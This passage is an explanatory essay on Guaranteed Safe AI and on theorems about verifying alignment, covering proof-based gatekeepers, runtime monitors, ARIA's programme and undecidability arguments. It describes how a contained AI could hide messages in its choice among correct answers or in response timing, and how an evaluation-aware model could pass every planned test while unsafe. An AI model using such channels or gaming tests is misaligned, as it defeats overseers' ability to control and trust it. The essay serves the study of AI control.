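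Certificates can also prove bounds on probabilities directly. Give every state of the system a score of zero or more, with a score of at least 1 for every unsafe state. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score. A system that starts with a score of 0.001 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of failure. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team at the University of Birmingham that works on them. (ARIA is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.)

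Much of the research therefore aims at claims of this form:

> In every world the model allows, the probability of violating the specification within n steps is at most p.

This guarantee covers every world in the model but allows failures up to a bound in each. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) added an aim to develop AI that estimates probabilities relative to a world model, and Ammann's 2026 plan describes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The word "guaranteed" suggests something stronger. Someone who works on the approach commented under Ammann's reply that the name is a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

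### Is proof the only path?

Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had taken a stronger position in 2023, when they argued that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. Omohundro restated the argument in another comment on Ammann's reply. He argued that a complex system without a proof of safety very likely has flaws, and that as AI systems become more powerful, they are likely to find and exploit every flaw. He concluded that any method that works against powerful AI must use proof.

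In Tegmark and Omohundro's design, a gatekeeper stands between the AI and anything it could affect. The AI can compute anything, but the gatekeeper accepts a solution only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Checking a proof takes little computation, and the program that does it can be a few hundred lines long. To stop an AI from getting around the gatekeeper, they also want proofs about the hardware, including sensors and chips that reveal any tampering.

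The argument gives a good reason to distrust systems without proofs, but it doesn't establish that having proofs makes a system safe. An AI that searches for every flaw will also search the parts the proofs don't cover, which is where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs. Attackers have also broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Extending the proofs to the hardware leaves fewer gaps, but the physical model of the hardware can also have gaps.

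Dalrymple and colleagues make the milder claim that tests alone are not enough for safety-critical AI. They recommend a mix of methods and say that making networks interpretable and proving properties of them directly might also work.

### Proofs about a simplified world

Dickson's main objection is that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had a proof that its landing software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down.

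The battery model has a gap of this kind because it leaves out how much energy the battery holds. A 20-megawatt-hour battery that supplies 40 megawatts is empty after half an hour at most. The proof is still valid then, but it no longer describes the real grid. The model was never a sound over-approximation, because it doesn't allow for the battery running out. Engineers would probably notice this omission, but they may miss others.

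Ammann agrees that no model is perfect and relies on a second layer of protection for the remaining errors. A runtime monitor checks whether what happens is something the model allows, and switches to a simpler backup controller if it isn't. On the grid, the backup might disconnect some factories that have agreed to this in advance. If the battery runs out at 49.8 hertz during a 40-megawatt shortfall, the frequency could reach 49.5 hertz in just under four seconds, so the monitor and the backup together would have to react in less time than that.

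A backup also helps with Dickson's complaint that guarantees may be possible only for short periods. In one design, the verifier repeatedly proves that the backup could still rescue the system after the next two steps, so it doesn't have to prove that the main controller will be safe for a year. This works well for systems that have a safe state to return to, though Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

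Dickson also argues that a guarantee about the world would need complete data on its initial conditions, which nobody can collect. The reply to this objection is stronger, because the battery proof holds for any starting frequency between 49.5 and 50.5, so nobody has to measure it precisely. But this works only if small differences stay small. In a system where they double at every step, an uncertainty of 0.01 grows to more than 10 after ten steps, and the range of possible outcomes soon becomes too wide to prove anything useful. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

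Someone also has to verify that the deployed system is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. Both would also have to work, though each is a more ordinary engineering problem than modelling society.

### Does the difficulty only move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a different objection to the three-part design in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

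The example in the talk is a machine that makes DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which would need roughly a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro answers that they meant something much easier. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else, even if an AI tries to subvert the machine.

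This reply makes the proof feasible, but it also supports Hatfield-Dodds's point, because the hard question is which sequences are harmless, and the board has to answer it without a proof. The proof ensures that nobody can get around the board's decision through the machine's software, which threat modelling alone couldn't do. But the world model can't be any better than the threat modelling behind it.

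Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps reviewers, who can ask where the grid model's figure of 40 megawatts came from. A network trained on grid data contains similar assumptions, but nobody can read them.

Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that supporters cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another complaint was that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But it does follow that nobody should describe the proof alone as a guarantee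 about the world.

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce, as the work of Anthropic and Theorem on open-source libraries suggests. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications. Ammann wants AI assistants to draft parts of a model and look for counterexamples, and human experts to audit the result.

### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as AI systems take on more general work. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on things outside the program, as alignment does. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

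Replacing harm with something measurable creates another problem, because a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If the grid controller can also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency in range by cutting off a hospital, and the proof would still hold. The engineers can add a rule about hospitals, but a capable system may find the next omission before they do. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve this, because even unlimited data is usually consistent with several different sets of preferences.

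The main reply is that a specification can define the states a system must never enter in one particular setting, instead of describing everything people value. It can also apply to a whole system when no one can specify the parts. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as recognizing a pedestrian, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to formalize. The approach is meant to contain a dangerous AI while still getting useful work out of it. Ammann doesn't recommend it for chatbots or claim that it solves alignment.

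Containment raises the problem of hidden messages. An AI could choose among several correct solutions in a way that carries information or does damage that no one has specified. If 1,000 schedules for a power grid are equally acceptable, the choice of one can carry about 10 bits. Ammann's remedy is to require a second proof, that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which is at most one bit. (It might still send signals through how long it takes to answer.)

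This restriction would leave most of what people use AI for, including nearly all conversation, outside the guarantee. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple estimated that tasks which could have such unique answers produce 5% to 12% of GDP.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the approach. It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and will end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce an AI that could use the tools, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade other countries to allow powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

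The machine learning part was to receive £18 million, almost a third of the budget. ARIA stopped it in November 2025, soon after applications closed, and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway.

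ARIA then cancelled the next funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the plan had relied on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. By May 2026, Ammann's plan called international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and made society's resilience to AI the new priority. Dalrymple still considers the original plan technically possible, but no longer expects governments and companies to agree to it.

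Most of the results so far are theoretical. Dalrymple said in the interview that there was nothing to try yet, and that useful tools should be ready at the end of 2027. One of these tools is Kolm, an early-stage database that checks proofs as many AI agents build them together. The blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* reports that the main project now involves only a few of the original theory teams, some of whom were to write a 300-page account of the mathematics by September 2026.

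The applications are at an early stage too. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and picked out promising uses. ARIA's description of the project doesn't include the kind of evidence that would answer Hatfield-Dodds, such as a failure probability or other measured result for a verified controller.

The new cybersecurity projects should produce results sooner. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams will build software with machine-checked security proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. This work has a precedent in HACMS, an American military programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real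 vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

A verified firewall could make a power grid much safer from attackers, but it would be only a limited test of Guaranteed Safe AI, because a firewall handles mostly digital messages, which are far easier to model than the grid behind it. To test the harder part of the proposal, researchers would need to prove a bound on a physical system's failure rate and then compare it with how often the system fails in use.

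## Theorems that no general method can verify alignment

Each proof described so far concerns a particular system. A program that could determine whether any given AI model is aligned would be far more useful, but Rice's theorem (1953) rules it out, at least if alignment depends only on what a model outputs. Several recent papers draw stronger conclusions from the theorem, some of which don't follow.

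### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which a given program will do on a given input. This can be very hard even for a short program. For example, a few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if they find one. Proving that this program never stops would prove the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

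In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem in every case. Suppose a program H did. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and halts if it is no. H's answer is therefore wrong when D is given its own code, so H can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for all programs whether they have it. One such property is never outputting the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover having fewer than 1,000 lines, which is a property of the code itself and is easy to check.

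### From halting to alignment

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that somebody has already written a judge, a program that approves or rejects any answer to any prompt. A model is aligned if it answers every prompt and the judge approves every answer. If a verifier V could decide this for all models, it could also solve the halting problem:

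1. Take any program M and any input i. The aim is to find out whether M halts on i.
2. Write a new model, M′. Whatever the prompt, M′ first runs M on i and throws away the result. It then gives an answer that the judge approves, such as a refusal.
3. If M halts on i, M′ gives an approved answer to every prompt, so it is aligned. If M runs forever, M′ never answers, so it is not aligned.
4. Give the code of M′ to V. The verdict "aligned" means that M halts on i, and "not aligned" means that it runs forever.

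Turing proved that no program can decide, for every M and i, whether M halts on i, so V can't exist. If a model that never answers counts as aligned because it is harmless, M′ can end with a harmful answer instead, which makes it misaligned exactly when M halts.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) had already used computability theory to argue that people could not contain an AI far more intelligent than they are.

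### All programs and one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replies that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, Rice's theorem did not prevent the proofs about seL4, and it would not prevent a proof that a particular model satisfies a given judge.

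The theorem also allows a verifier that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown". *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems in programming languages, which restrict what programmers can write so that particular properties become decidable. A type checker may reject a program because one line adds a number to a word, even if that line would never run. It rejects some correct programs so that it never accepts one with this kind of error.

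Alfonseca and colleagues considered arbitrary programs because a superintelligence might be able to run any program. The Cambridge researchers answer that developers could build the AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. This answer was easier to accept in 2021, before AI agents routinely wrote and ran their own code. Developers would now need a proof about the environment in which that code runs, for example that it limits running time and network access.

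Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties that depend on more than a program's outputs. Alignment may be such a property if it means pursuing the intended aims, since two systems with different aims can give identical outputs. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an algorithm could decide if a machine is moral or contained. This removes one argument that alignment is impossible to verify in general, but it doesn't provide a way to verify it.

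### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues leave open the possibility of provably aligned AI. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of their paper, they propose starting from a few models and operations proven to have a given property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, all with that property.

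The main example is the property of always halting. A neural network layer performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always halts, and so does a stack of layers. A language model could go on producing tokens forever, so operators limit the length of its answers. An agent runs the model in a loop, which needs its own limit, such as a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

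A system that halts on every prompt always gives an answer to judge, although it may still be misaligned. A filter can run the judge on each answer and replace any rejected one with a refusal. The combined system satisfies the judge on every prompt, and nobody has to verify the model inside it. The proved limit on an agent's payments, described earlier, works in much the same way. The system's safety depends on the judge, and nobody knows how to write one that identifies harmful answers exactly.

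Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, through a utility function of the form

> U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This works only if the system really pursues that utility, which is the kind of thing the verifier was supposed to establish. A counter outside the model doesn't need this assumption.

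### Finite but too large to check

A deployed language model has a fixed context window (a limit on how much text it can take in) and computes with numbers of limited precision. It is therefore finite, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts this and argues that the obstacle for such models is cost. In principle, someone could run the model on every prompt and have the judge check every answer. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the number of prompts with n tokens is

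> 100,000ⁿ = 10⁵ⁿ

A context window of a million tokens allows about 10 to the power of 5 million prompts. A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished all the seven-token prompts, but less than 0.01% of the eight-token ones. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number of steps, which is fewer than the number of five-token prompts.

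However, a large number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. There are far more files under 64 MB than prompts of a million tokens, and Claude's proofs about open-source libraries cover all of those files without testing each one. Such proofs use regularities in the code, such as a loop that treats every byte the same way. Large language models may also have regularities that a short proof could use, but so far researchers have produced such proofs only for very small networks. In the worst case a network has no such regularities, which is why checking ReLU networks is NP-complete.

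This weakens an argument in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every model of a theory. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is right for an exact property of a finite machine, but the shortest proof may take almost as much work as checking every case, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever manage to prove it.

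### Two out of three

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite systems doesn't solve the problem. The paper, from June, claims that no verifier for AGI can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies an unsafe system.
- Completeness: it certifies every safe system.
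- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal had published a similar trilemma in March, and showed that a verifier can meet any two of the three conditions. Reluplex-style solvers are sound and complete for suitable properties but can take exponential time. Faster tools that only calculate bounds are sound but leave some safe networks uncertified. A test with a pass mark can be fast and pass every safe system, but it will also pass some unsafe ones. In Agarwal's experiment on a network with 32 hidden units, a bounding method proved a property for up to 49% of an input region and gave no verdict on the larger areas tested.

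One of Agarwal's two arguments is that a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs. Suppose a system outputs 1 whenever its input, between 0 and 1, is above θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range can't distinguish them. But a verifier that reads the system's parameters can compare θ with 0.05 directly, so the argument shows a limit on testing but not on proof.

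Gumbau Mezquita relies instead on two facts about finite systems. Even one finite system can take too long to check, as with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. No general method can check all finite systems at once, because Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in every finite structure. The proof uses the halting problem again. For any program, a logician can write a statement that describes a complete run of it, and some finite structure satisfies that statement exactly when the program halts. A computer can check all structures up to any given size, but however large that size is, a larger structure might still make the statement false.

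Gumbau Mezquita therefore objects that the approach of Melo and colleagues certifies one system at a time, while an AGI needs a guarantee that covers every system it might turn itself into. But a real machine has limited memory, so its guarantee never has to cover structures of every size. Within that limit, the problem is again how much computation verification requires.

The theorems of Turing, Rice and Trakhtenbrot are standard, and so are the worst-case complexity results. The conclusion about AGI depends on the paper's definitions. Under these definitions, alignment is a set of acceptable input-output functions, and one bad answer to any of infinitely many inputs violates it. An AGI can run any program and modify itself without restriction. A system whose behaviour has stopped changing counts as "narrow", so a model with fixed weights is narrow however many subjects it can handle. It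 is therefore unsurprising that only narrow systems can have lasting certificates.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita considers a rule that turns each program into its next version, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same safety status under the rule is a property of a program's behaviour.

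One condition is that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Developers can avoid this by allowing only changes that come with a checked proof of safety, although this means refusing some safe changes. Another condition is that programs that behave identically still do so after the step. Real self-modification may not meet this condition, because it works on the code, and two programs that behave identically can have different code.

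Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no program can predict whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe, but an example in the paper shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule for producing the next version always gives a program that answers at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one won't be. No one can decide in general, though, whether the current version is safe. Prediction is impossible for some other rules, such as one where the next version runs an arbitrary program and does harm if that program finishes.

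The paper also argues that a second AGI can't provide the missing certificate, because a supervisor able to audit an AGI must be an AGI too, and would need its own supervisor. But a small proof checker that never modifies itself can check proofs about much more complex systems.

### Passing every planned test

Gumbau Mezquita's last result concerns verification schemes that judge a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage. The testers choose these sets in advance, and the number of possible inputs is unlimited. The scheme is "faithful", meaning that it certifies any system whose observed behaviour is all correct. For every such scheme, some system passes at every stage without ever being safe:

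> If the scheme will check this input at the current stage, answer correctly. Otherwise, answer wrongly.

This impossibility theorem applies to testing, but not to a verifier that reads a system's code and checks a proof about it. Switching from proof to testing because of Rice's theorem therefore doesn't avoid impossibility theorems.

This result doesn't rule out bounded claims, because they don't require correct behaviour on every input. If testers draw the prompts at random after the developer has fixed the model, a system that answers nearly everything wrongly will almost certainly fail the first test, and the usual zero-failure bound still holds. The construction is a much better description of a model with evaluation awareness, meaning one that can recognize tests. Such a model doesn't need to know the prompts in advance, so drawing them at random doesn't help.

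*The Alignment Trap* (2025) says that impossibility results generally still apply to claims that allow a small failure probability. This is right for Rice's theorem, because "fails on at most 0.1% of prompts" is also a property of a program's behaviour, so no program can decide it for all programs. Random testing avoids the theorem by accepting some wrong verdicts. Testers also have to set a time limit and count a missing answer as a failure, so they would reject M′ if M took longer than the limit to halt, even though M′ is aligned by definition.

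### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) uses these theorems as part of a broader argument that human values don't provide a single fixed target, that no general method can guarantee that a system meets a target in open-ended use, and that aligned systems can still cause harm together.

Großmann supports the second claim by citing Agarwal, Alfonseca and colleagues, and newer results about filters. These newer results include language models constructed so that no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and settings in which filtering the answers is also intractable. This is a further difficulty for the filter that Melo and colleagues propose. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, but argues that a general guarantee has to cover the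 worst case. The paper therefore uses "not solvable" in a weaker sense than its title suggests.

Großmann also doubts that approximate alignment is enough, because rare failures add up over millions of uses and could spread if a system copies itself. The third claim affects both kinds of assurance, since neither a proof nor a test of one agent covers what many agents do together.

Großmann objects that the guarantees of Guaranteed Safe AI depend on the specification and the world model, and its supporters accept that they do. Some researchers have responded to the general difficulty by choosing a narrower target. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarizes two papers, one proving that alignment in general is hard even in favourable conditions, and the other giving formal guarantees for corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction and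 shutdown. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are even easier to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.
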